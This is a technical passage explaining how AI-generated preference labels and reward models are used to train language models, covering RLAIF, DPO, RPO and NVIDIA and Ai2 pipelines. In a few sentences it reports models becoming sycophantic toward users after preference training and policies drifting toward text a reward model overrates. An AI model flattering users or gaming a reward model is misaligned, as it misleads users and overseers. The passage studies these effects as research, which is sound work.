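### Copying a stronger model's answers instead

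A developer with access to a strong model can use it to write answers instead of judging them, then train the policy on those answers with ordinary SFT. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this often worked at least as well.

They noticed that popular recipes for RLAIF used two different models. The policy first imitated answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then the stronger GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs. An improvement in the second stage might therefore come from the better model rather than from the comparisons. To test this, the researchers took a fixed set of prompts from ShareGPT and several openly available base models. For the RLAIF version, they trained each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO on AI-labelled pairs from the rest. For the SFT version, they trained each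 model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

RLAIF improved on imitation of GPT-3.5, often by more than 10 percentage points. But plain imitation of GPT-4 or Claude matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When the first stage used the stronger model's answers instead, adding AI feedback brought little or no further benefit.

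Sharma and colleagues explain this by which responses the policy is trained on. They simulated a choice between 100 actions, in which a strong teacher's actions ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Training with perfectly accurate labels on its own actions improved the student, but so few of those actions were excellent that it ended up worse than a student that had copied the teacher. The preference pairs in their main experiments were less restrictive than this simulation. One response in each pair came from the teacher, because that produced better policies. Labels on a policy's own responses should be more useful when some of those responses are already better than the teacher's.

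The evaluation was unusually favourable to RLAIF because the language model that judged the responses had also labelled the training pairs, using the same prompt. It compared each policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. A policy trained on that judge's preferences should have had an advantage, so it is striking that imitation did as well. However, no human raters checked the result, and a policy that imitated GPT-4 may have learned a style that GPT-4 rates more highly than people would.

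This critique doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' main result, which compared AI labels with human labels. Sharma and colleagues had no human labels and used DPO without a separate reward model, so their results don't directly show whether a reward model trained on AI labels is worse than one trained on human labels. The critique does apply to Lee and colleagues' comparison with SFT. In their main summarization experiment, the SFT model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, while the AI labels came from PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model. Nobody trained an SFT model on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large, which might have closed some of the gap.

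However, the experiments with a labeller no stronger than the policy are hard to explain as hidden imitation of a better model. A reasonable reading is that AI feedback can produce a real gain by itself, but that imitation takes fewer resources and is worth trying first when a stronger model is available. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to imitate. The result is also hard to apply to human feedback, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, whereas a language model can often write an answer with less computation than it needs to read and compare two.

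### Why random errors average out and shared bias does not

The smallest PaLM model's labels agreed with people's only 62.7% of the time, but raters still liked the policy trained on them. That is possible if many of the model's errors were random.

Suppose careful labellers would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, but random slips reverse 20% of the labels. Response A then wins 74% of the time. In general, if the true probability is $p$ and slips reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels, the probability that A wins becomes:

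$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses. The reward model learns a smaller score difference, 1.05 instead of 2.20 in this example, but puts the two responses in the right order. More data makes the estimate more precise, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points after a hundred comparisons of this kind and about 0.4 after ten thousand. In practice, a reward model is trained on thousands of pairs that differ in similar ways, rather than on one repeated pair, and it fits one set of weights to all of them. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on the smallest PaLM model's labels predicted human choices with 66.4% accuracy, slightly better than the labels themselves, although the two figures come from different test pairs.

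Collecting more labels does not remove a labeller's bias. Suppose the labeller favours length and picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. With more labels, the reward model only estimates that 70% more precisely. It learns to score the longer answer about 0.85 points higher, and a policy trained on those scores learns to write longer answers.

People have biases too, as the longer summaries after RLHF suggest. But forty contractors make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while every label from a single AI comes from the same weights. This is one reason to build variation into AI labelling. The order of the responses has nothing to do with their quality, so reversing it and averaging the two results cancels a preference for either position. Anthropic's random choice of principles limits the influence of any one badly worded principle. Neither method corrects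 a preference for length, because a developer can't lengthen a response without changing what it says.

Asking the same labeller again and averaging its answers reduces only the error that varies between attempts. In *Constitutional AI*, averaging five samples of reasoning gave a small improvement, but when Lee and colleagues tried something similar with PaLM, its labels agreed with people less.

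Combining labels from several people helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeller matched the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three labellers matched them 77% of the time. If every disagreement had been an independent error, equally likely on every pair, the majority would have matched them about 81% of the time. Some pairs were harder than others and the researchers' own judgements were noisy, which could help explain the gap, but the labellers may also have shared a view that the researchers didn't.

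A difference of view is not an error at all. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that the standard Bradley-Terry model treats all labellers as if they had the same preferences, and that ignoring their differences can bias the estimated reward. One correction gives each labeller a reliability number $\beta$ and multiplies the score difference by it:

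$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_i-r_j)}}$$

A labeller with a high $\beta$ usually chooses the answer with the higher score, while a labeller with a $\beta$ near zero chooses almost at random. Modelling this difference lets a developer learn more from careful labellers than from careless ones, but a single score still can't represent two careful labellers who want different things. If 60% of labellers prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, the score will favour short answers however many labels the developer collects. The developer then has to decide whether to aim for the average preference or train separate scores for different groups.

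### Fixing the label before writing the response

A developer can avoid some labelling errors by choosing the label before generating the second response. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a language model write one response to a prompt, then randomly choose whether the second should be better or worse. The model receives the first response and a list of qualities, such as relevance and completeness, and rewrites the response to improve or worsen it on some of them. To make a summary worse, for example, it might leave out a main point and introduce a factual error. The developer doesn't need a judge to compare the two responses, but can add one as a final check.

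Shen and colleagues justify this by working out how wrong labels affect training. Training on AI labels is equivalent to training on correct labels with each example weighted by the probability of its label in the AI data divided by that label's probability in human data. Suppose people would prefer the worse of two responses only 2% of the time, and the AI labeller reverses 10% of labels. The wrong label then appears 11.6% of the time, so it has 5.8 times the influence it should, while the right label has about 0.9 times. With errors this rare and evenly spread, the reward model would still rank the two responses correctly. Errors concentrated on certain kinds of response do more damage because they could reverse the ranking.

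RMBoost's second responses are artificial. A policy doesn't normally produce deliberately damaged versions of its own answers, so the reward model trains on contrasts that may be rare in later use. Shen and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if it prevents enough labelling errors. In their tests on question answering, general instructions and summaries, the method led to more accurate reward models than other ways of generating preference data, and to policies that won more comparisons. However, it won't remove a shared bias. If the model generating the responses favours longer answers, it will lengthen the responses it is asked to improve.

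### Mixing human and AI labels

Simply adding AI labels to human ones may achieve little. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both, and raters preferred the policy trained with it to the SFT model 71% of the time. With human labels alone, the figure was 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use a small amount of careful human work to steer a much larger amount of AI labelling. Their team at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, kept 26 million, and used them to train Bradley-Terry reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

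The first stage covered about a million pairs. For each, a language model described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need. Human annotators then checked a small portion of the pairs. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers call the human-checked labels gold and the rest, which language models produced, silver.

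The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones to find its mistakes. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool, taking more where the model had done badly. They retrieved eight pairs for a wrong answer, four for a correct answer to which the model had given a probability of 0.6, and one for a correct answer at 0.9. They then gave several language models the most similar gold examples with their human labels, and had each model label the new pairs more than once. They combined the answers, added them to the silver data and trained the reward model again, for eight rounds in total.

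The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any human work. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could stay unchanged. If not, the language models judged it again, guided by gold examples. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on human-checked labels alone and used it to test whether the existing labels were consistent with human judgement. Agreement is weak evidence when both sides have the same bias. For example, a pair passes if its original label and the reward model both favour a response for its length. The separate model offers some protection, to the extent that the annotators themselves avoided the bias.

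Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured how much each part of the first round added to average accuracy on public reward-model benchmarks. Filtering the data with language models, without human guidance, added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation added 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points over unguided AI labelling. The researchers suggest that their AI judges may not have been good enough. Another possibility is that the judges tended to repeat earlier models' mistakes, since language models had already labelled much of the public data.

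That experiment tested something different from Lee and colleagues' experiment, although its result looks worse for AI labels. Lee and colleagues found that AI labels could train a policy that people liked. The Skywork team started with a reward model already trained on carefully filtered data, and found that further AI labelling added almost nothing to what it had learned.

Whether human labels were better depended on how they were collected. In another experiment, the same annotators labelled comparable sets of pairs under three conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, roughly as in many human preference datasets, their labels raised the reward model's average accuracy from 71.0% to 71.4%. With the descriptions and guidelines written by the language model, it reached 72.1%. With search engines, AI assistants and the full checking procedure, it reached 74.2%.

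## Choosing and ranking responses to make training data

A developer can use a reward model to sort text that nobody has read, then train another model on the result. For example, suppose a policy generates four answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue," and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores them.

| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, with a comparison that a child could follow | 5.2 |
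| B | Correct, but leaves one technical term unexplained | 4.6 |
| C | Vague, with no clear mistake | 3.1 |
| D | Claims that the sky reflects the sea | 1.0 |

A filter with a threshold of 4 keeps A and B as examples for SFT. Best-of-4 sampling keeps only A. To make a preference pair for DPO, the developer takes A as the chosen response and one of the other three as the rejected response.

### Keeping good answers for SFT

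A threshold keeps a different number of answers for each prompt. It keeps two here, but might keep all four answers to an easier prompt and none to a harder one. Some of that variation may be unrelated to quality, because a Bradley-Terry model's scores aren't comparable between prompts.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Lambert calls the method rejection sampling when the developer then trains on the selected answers. His example has five prompts with four answers each. Choosing the best answer to each prompt covers all five prompts, while choosing the five highest-scoring answers overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose best answer scored only 0.6.

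Best-of-n keeps an answer even when all the candidates for a prompt are bad, so a developer can also discard the best candidate if its score is very low.

Generating more candidates per prompt raises the expected score of the best one, but the benefit shrinks quickly. According to Lambert, successful projects have used 10 to 30 or more per prompt. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 10 about 1.5 and the best of 30 about 2.0. Going from 10 candidates to 30 triples the compute needed for generation and raises the expected best score by about half a standard deviation.

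Choosing the highest-scoring response raises quality less than it raises the score, because part of that response's lead often comes from the reward model's errors. If score and quality had a correlation of 0.6, the highest-scoring of 30 responses would be about 2.0 standard deviations above average in score but only about 1.2 in quality. Heavy selection also makes the data less varied and less like the policy's normal output.

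Lambert recommends training a second model, as a control, on answers picked at random from the same candidates. If the model trained on the high-scoring answers does no better, the reward model isn't providing useful information about those prompts. Without this control, a developer could easily credit the reward model with an improvement that extra training on any reasonable answers would have produced.

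### Training on a preference pair

SFT on the best of four answers discards the policy's other three, including D, which contains a mistake that the policy should learn to avoid. DPO uses one of those discarded answers as the rejected response.

DPO starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for changing the policy too much. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy. The reference is usually the SFT model that training started from. As Lambert shows, the policy that best achieves this goal is:

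$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward. The best policy is the reference policy with the probabilities of high-reward responses raised. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, but calculating it is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible response.

Solving the equation for the reward gives:

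$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the reference policy does, and negative if it makes the response less likely. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the developer compares two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference between the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

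$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model, but the scores are computed from the policy's own probabilities. The reward model's scores of 5.2 and 1.0 only determined which response was chosen and which was rejected, and they don't appear in the loss.

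Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy starts out identical to the reference. Both implicit rewards are then 0, and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the log-probability of A has fallen by 2 and that of D by 12. Multiplying the difference of 10 by $\beta$ gives 1.0, so the loss is now 0.31. The lower loss counts as an improvement, even though the policy is now about seven times less likely to write A.

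The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* reports that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily during DPO while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen response was very good. According to Lambert, researchers have suggested that the lost probability goes to responses unlike anything in the training data, but the practical effect isn't well understood.

NVIDIA also found that long training with DPO tended to improve one benchmark at the expense of others. To limit both problems, it added a small SFT loss on the chosen response, which trains the policy to keep that response likely. Because the policy then learns to imitate the chosen response as well as prefer it, the response's absolute quality matters. NVIDIA therefore used its reward model to select pairs with a good chosen response wherever it had no answer key or other check.

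### Which answer to reject

The developer still has to decide which answer to pair with A. If the reward model's scores are well calibrated, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a labeller would agree with each choice.

| Rejected response | Score gap | Probability that a labeller prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| B (near miss) | 0.6 | 65% |
| C | 2.1 | 89% |
| D (worst) | 4.2 | 98.5% |

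Using the worst answer gives the most reliable label, whereas about a third of labellers would disagree with the label on the near miss. But if the policy rarely claims that the sky reflects the sea, it has little to learn from avoiding that claim, and it may still need to learn the difference between A and B. Choosing at random among the three gives a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

Developers have used all of these approaches. NVIDIA made some deliberately difficult pairs from repeated attempts by its best model. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) paired the highest-scoring response with a random one. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) sampled five responses from the policy and paired the best with the worst.

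In *Anyprefer*'s language experiments, the judge was GPT-4o, which could search the web and consult a ready-made reward model. GPT-4o then graded each finished pair of responses. If the grade was below a threshold, the system revised the instructions for both the policy and the judge and tried again. *Anyprefer* reports an average improvement of 18.55% on five language datasets. The policy was LLaMA-2-7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, so much of the improvement may have come from the judge's knowledge and web access.

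Some evidence favours pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes an attempt to update the preference data for the previous generation, OLMo 2. Ai2 first replaced the models that wrote the responses with better ones, which brought no improvement. It got better results when it also selected pairs for a large difference between the chosen and rejected responses. One likely reason is that when every model in the pool is good, even the worst response is too close in quality to the best.

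Ai2 also used delta learning, which creates a difference in quality between two responses without scoring them. A large model writes the chosen response and a very small one writes the rejected response. Lambert explains that this goes against earlier advice to take some of the responses from the policy itself, so that training changes the probabilities of text the policy would actually write. In delta learning, the difference between the responses matters more than which models wrote them.

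### Pairs for training a better reward model

A reward model can also label pairs to train its successor. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) makes training data this way by pairing the best and worst of N responses. For the sky prompt, with N equal to 4, the pair would be A and D. The researchers used an N of 64.

They trained a base preference model on half of each dataset of human comparisons. They then took the prompts from the other half, ignored the human labels, and had the policy write 64 responses to each prompt. The base model compared responses two at a time in a tournament to find the best and the worst. They dropped pairs if the base model wasn't confident enough about them or if the policy was unlikely to write one of the responses. Finally, they trained a new reward model on equal amounts of the original human comparisons and the synthetic ones.

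Training on a model's own labels can produce a better model, partly because the labels are more accurate than usual. Extreme pairs are easier to label correctly than random ones, so the base model makes fewer mistakes on them. The new pairs also come from the policy whose responses the reward model will later score, while the human comparisons may involve quite different text.

Pace and colleagues prove a theorem that if the base model's predicted probability is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then as N grows, the probability that the pair has the correct label is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, at least 80% of the labels would be correct. This is a strong assumption because it has to hold for every possible pair. Choosing the highest-rated of 64 responses is also likely to turn up one that the base model badly overrates, and the theorem doesn't cover a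 model that makes occasional large errors.

The experiments are more convincing because they include a test on human comparisons that neither model had trained on. Accuracy rose by up to about 2.3%, compared with the roughly 1% that Stiennon and colleagues found from doubling the human data. The gains were larger when the base model was better. Responses selected by the new reward model also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 and by a separate model trained on human labels. But the method can't correct a bias in the base model, such as a preference for long answers, and may strengthen it.

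Generating 64 responses per prompt takes a lot of computation. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create new examples without generating text, by making small random changes to the vectors that a language model computes for existing responses. They report that this produces better reward models than text-based methods do and generates examples 18 times faster. Because the new examples are variations on existing ones, they can't include a kind of mistake that is missing from the original data.

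### NVIDIA's pipeline in 2024

NVIDIA combined most of these methods to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with only about 20,000 human-annotated examples. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* documents the whole process.

The first step was to create prompts. Mixtral listed broad topics and divided them into subtopics, which came to about 3,000 with some added by hand. It then wrote questions about each topic. The first versions were usually very short, so NVIDIA had Mixtral rewrite them to be more detailed and specific. The starting point for maths and programming questions was keywords instead of topics, with 17,000 for maths and 12,000 for programming.

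NVIDIA added prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs". It also made two-turn prompts, which contain a question, an answer and a follow-up question. It took real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If a prompt was flagged as potentially unsafe, NVIDIA removed it from the SFT data but kept it in the preference data so that the policy could learn to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

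NVIDIA gave the chat model a personality in its instructions when it played the user in the SFT conversations, and removed phrases such as "Thank you for" from the user's messages because real users are less polite. The chat model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same result every time. This left only one version of each conversation to score, so NVIDIA filtered the conversations by a score threshold instead of using best-of-n.

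The preference data needed several responses per prompt. NVIDIA used programs to check responses to verifiable instructions, and answer keys to check solutions to problems from two maths datasets, GSM8K and MATH. It then paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

Most prompts had no such check. At first NVIDIA used an LLM judge, which compared each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders. NVIDIA kept the pair only if the judge picked the same response both times. It later switched to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which was more accurate on the Chat-Hard part of RewardBench, a public test in which a model picks the better of two responses. In Chat-Hard, the two responses are difficult to tell apart. The reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

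That gave NVIDIA a good reason to replace its own judge, but it doesn't show that LLM judges in general were that much worse. The report doesn't name the judge in this comparison, and elsewhere it gives a Chat-Hard score of 74.3% for a version of GPT-4. The benchmark measures only how accurately a model picks responses, and NVIDIA didn't report training the same policy on both sets of labels to see how much the difference mattered.

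NVIDIA repeated the whole process as its models improved. The first version, trained on data generated by Mixtral, was already better than Mixtral, and NVIDIA concludes that the model generating the data doesn't limit how good the model trained on it can be. That is true of the complete process, but NVIDIA was still pretraining the base model at the same time, so part of each improvement came from a stronger base model.

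The final version went through SFT on about 800,000 programming examples, then on 200,000 examples of all kinds. It then went through DPO on 160,000 preference pairs, followed by three rounds of training on 300,000 pairs with a method NVIDIA had developed to use the size of the score gap.

### Using the size of the gap

DPO ignores how large the gap in reward is between the two responses in a pair. The gap is 4.2 if the developer pairs A with D, but only 0.6 if the developer pairs A with B. Both pairs have the same label, and in both cases DPO trains the policy to make the difference in probability as large as possible. This makes sense for D, which is wrong, but B is a good answer, and there is no reason to make the policy much less likely to write it. NVIDIA describes this as "unlearning" high-quality responses.

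Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) gives each pair a target instead. Let $a$ be the difference between the implicit rewards, which is the expression in brackets in the DPO loss. Let $b$ be the gap between the reward model's scores, multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$ that NVIDIA set to 1:

$$a = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}, \qquad b = \eta\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)$$

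The RPO loss converts both to probabilities, $p = \sigma(a)$ and $q = \sigma(b)$, and measures the distance between them:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is zero when $a$ equals $b$ and positive otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, the policy reaches the target for A and B when the ratio of A's probability to B's is 1.8 times the ratio in the reference policy. For A and D, the ratio has to be 67 times as large as in the reference policy.

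The gradient with respect to $a$ is $\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)$, compared with $\sigma(a) - 1$ for DPO. The table shows how strongly each method widens the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, at the start of training and after that difference has reached 1.0.

| | A and B (gap 0.6) | A and D (gap 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RPO at the start | 0.15 | 0.49 |
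| DPO at a difference of 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| RPO at a difference of 1.0 | −0.09 | 0.25 |

For A and D, the two methods are almost the same. For A and B, RPO starts much more gently, and the negative number means it narrows the difference once the policy has passed the target, while DPO continues to widen it.

The loss has the same effect as the soft labels in *Constitutional AI*, with $\sigma(b)$ as the label. The soft label would be 0.65 for A and B, and 0.985 for A and D. Sun and colleagues, who extended the method at NVIDIA, show that DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite. Several other methods fit the framework. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, gives every pair the same finite target.

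RPO depends more on the reward model than DPO does. If the reward model ranks two responses correctly but exaggerates the gap between them, the error does no harm in DPO but gives RPO the wrong target. The scale of the scores also matters in RPO, because doubling every score doubles every target unless the developer adjusts $\eta$.

### How much each stage helped

NVIDIA tested the model after each stage. The table leaves out the programming stage that came first.

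| Benchmark | General SFT | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions, prompt-level strict accuracy, %) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths, %) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming, %) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, %) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
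| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |

The most striking result is on IFEval, where the score rose from 61.7% after DPO to 79.9% at the end. RPO and the reward model behind it seem to have helped, but the table doesn't isolate how much either contributed.

The reward model probably had little to do with the rise on IFEval. The benchmark tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check, and NVIDIA used programs to label its training pairs for such instructions. It also took the instruction templates for its prompts from the paper that introduced IFEval. For GSM8K, too, the policy had trained on preference pairs from the benchmark's own training set, labelled with an answer key. Training for ordinary conversation depended more on the reward model's labels, and the conversation score rose by 0.23 points out of 10 from SFT to the final model.

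RPO may not explain all of the improvement either, because NVIDIA changed several things at once. Compared with the DPO stage, the first round of RPO used nearly twice as many pairs, a looser filter on the chosen responses and a weaker SFT loss. It also started from a model already trained with DPO and used that model as the reference policy.

Sun and colleagues later compared DPO and RPO under more controlled conditions. They used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward both to label the training data and to evaluate the results, so they could directly measure how well each method optimized the reward model's preferences. They trained SFT versions of Llama 3 on pairs of best and random responses to the same 120,000 prompts. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the DPO policy beat the SFT model on 70.5% of test prompts and the RPO policy on 69.1%, a difference within the margin of error. With the 70-billion-parameter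 model, the figures were 81.7% and 78.7%, each from a single run.

These results suggest that using the size of the gap brings little benefit when the goal is a higher reward. The main comparison measured only the reward, so the results don't rule out the benefit NVIDIA originally claimed, which was to avoid damaging the policy's other abilities. Sun and colleagues also found that further rounds of training, each with new responses from the latest policy, continued to help. The extra rounds may therefore explain some of NVIDIA's gains, although most of the rise on IFEval came in the first round.

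### How open pipelines select data now

Developers who publish their methods have since moved away from using one reward model to select most responses. They use automatic checks for more kinds of tasks, and they often have the policy learn directly from a stronger model instead of scoring the policy's responses.

Ai2's Tülu 3, released in November 2024, was an early example of the change. Lambert, who worked on it, describes three stages. The first was SFT on about a million examples, mostly synthetic. The second was preference training on about a million pairs. A strong language model judged the responses, some of which came from the policy. The third was reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with answers that a program could check. Labeling the pairs and checking the answers did not require a separately trained reward model.

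Ai2's later model, Olmo 3, kept the three stages but changed the preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the composition. About half of the data, 125,000 pairs, came from delta learning. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses in these pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. For another 125,000 pairs, a GPT model judged the responses, and Ai2 selected pairs with a large difference in quality. The last 10,000 pairs were conversations with several turns.

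According to *Olmo 3*, the two main kinds of data improved different abilities, and combining them worked better than using either alone. As Ai2 added more delta-learning pairs, performance peaked at different amounts for different tasks, so the best amount depended on which abilities Ai2 cared about most.

Delta learning avoids the expense of running a judge, but it gives the developer little control over what the policy learns. The policy learns to prefer whatever distinguishes the large model's responses from the small model's, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports one possible example. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced more of this behaviour than training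 only on the GPT-judged pairs. A scoring step could in principle catch such a habit, but only if the judge didn't share it.

NVIDIA changed its approach more radically. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes the company's first large-scale use of reinforcement learning after SFT, with training on many kinds of tasks at once. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) added a stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which NVIDIA used again for the larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026).

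In this method, NVIDIA first makes several copies of the policy and trains each to specialise in one area, such as reasoning or using software tools. These copies become teachers. The policy then writes its own response to a prompt, and the teacher for that area computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is:

$$A_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

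If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is 0.92, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is −0.92. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward model would give one score for the whole response. At this stage NVIDIA doesn't need a checker or a reward model, and it doesn't have to select responses, because the student can learn from both good and bad ones.

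Lambert notes that developers are far from unanimous about this method, but several recent open models use it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has nine specialised teachers, and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten.

NVIDIA's pipeline still uses a reward model to train teachers. The teachers for reasoning and tool use learn mostly from tasks with a checkable result, but the conversation teacher learns mainly from a generative reward model because few answers in conversation can be checked. This model compares each response with a fixed one from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, and NVIDIA averages its scores on the criteria in a rubric. The conversation teacher handles 20% of the prompts in the first part of distillation and 30% in the second, so the reward model's preferences and any biases can still reach the final policy.

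Developers also still use simple threshold filters when they need enormous amounts of text. To improve Nemotron 3.5 Super's performance in Indian languages, NVIDIA had Gemma translate English documents into twelve languages, then compare each translation with the original and score it from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75. Gemma rewrote the rest to fix the errors it had identified, and NVIDIA kept only the rewrites that passed a second check.

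A fixed threshold is easier to justify for translation than for open-ended answers, because the judge can compare each translation with its source text. But Gemma was judging its own translations, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the model may have favoured them. For ten other languages with less available text, NVIDIA used a separate translation model and kept Gemma as the judge, with a different threshold for each language.

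## Using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model at every training step, on responses that the policy has just written.

### One training step

Each training step has five parts:

1. The policy writes one or more responses to every prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty if the policy has become more likely to write that response than the reference policy (usually the SFT model).
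4. The program compares the result with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would normally score on that prompt. The difference is the response's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

The updated policy then generates the responses for the next step. To train the reasoning teacher for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used 256 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA chose the version produced after 80 steps, which had been trained on about 328,000 scored responses. Because a response could run to 131,072 tokens, NVIDIA generated responses and trained the policy at the same time rather than waiting for the slowest responses to finish. A response could therefore come from a version of the policy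 up to two updates old.

The penalty comes from the same goal that DPO starts from. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy, weighted by $\beta$. For a single response, the program can estimate the divergence as $\log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which is how much the response's log-probability has risen since training began.

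Of the four answers about why the sky is blue, A scored 5.2 and B scored 4.6. If training has raised the log-probability of A by 8 and that of B by 1, then with a $\beta$ of 0.1 the penalties are 0.8 and 0.1, which leaves A with 4.4 and B with 4.5. Training now slightly favours B, although the reward model still scores A higher.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. If training reached the best trade-off between the score and the penalty, the ratio of A's probability to B's would grow by a factor of $e^{0.6/\beta}$, which is about 1.8 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 400 when $\beta$ is 0.1. With no penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring response, however strange it was. The right $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

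Lee and colleagues used a slightly different form, which multiplies the reward by $1-\beta$, and set $\beta$ to 0.05. They included the penalty because without it a policy can drift towards unnatural text that the reward model scores highly. To decide which version of the policy to keep, they shortlisted four with high scores, had a language model compare each one's responses with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

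Some developers now leave the penalty out. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs without it, on tasks such as software engineering and chart reading. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the result, because a test of whether code works stays valid even when the code is unusual, while a reward model's score is less reliable on unusual text.

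### Turning scores into advantages

The main reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how they calculate the baseline and how much one batch of scores can change the policy.

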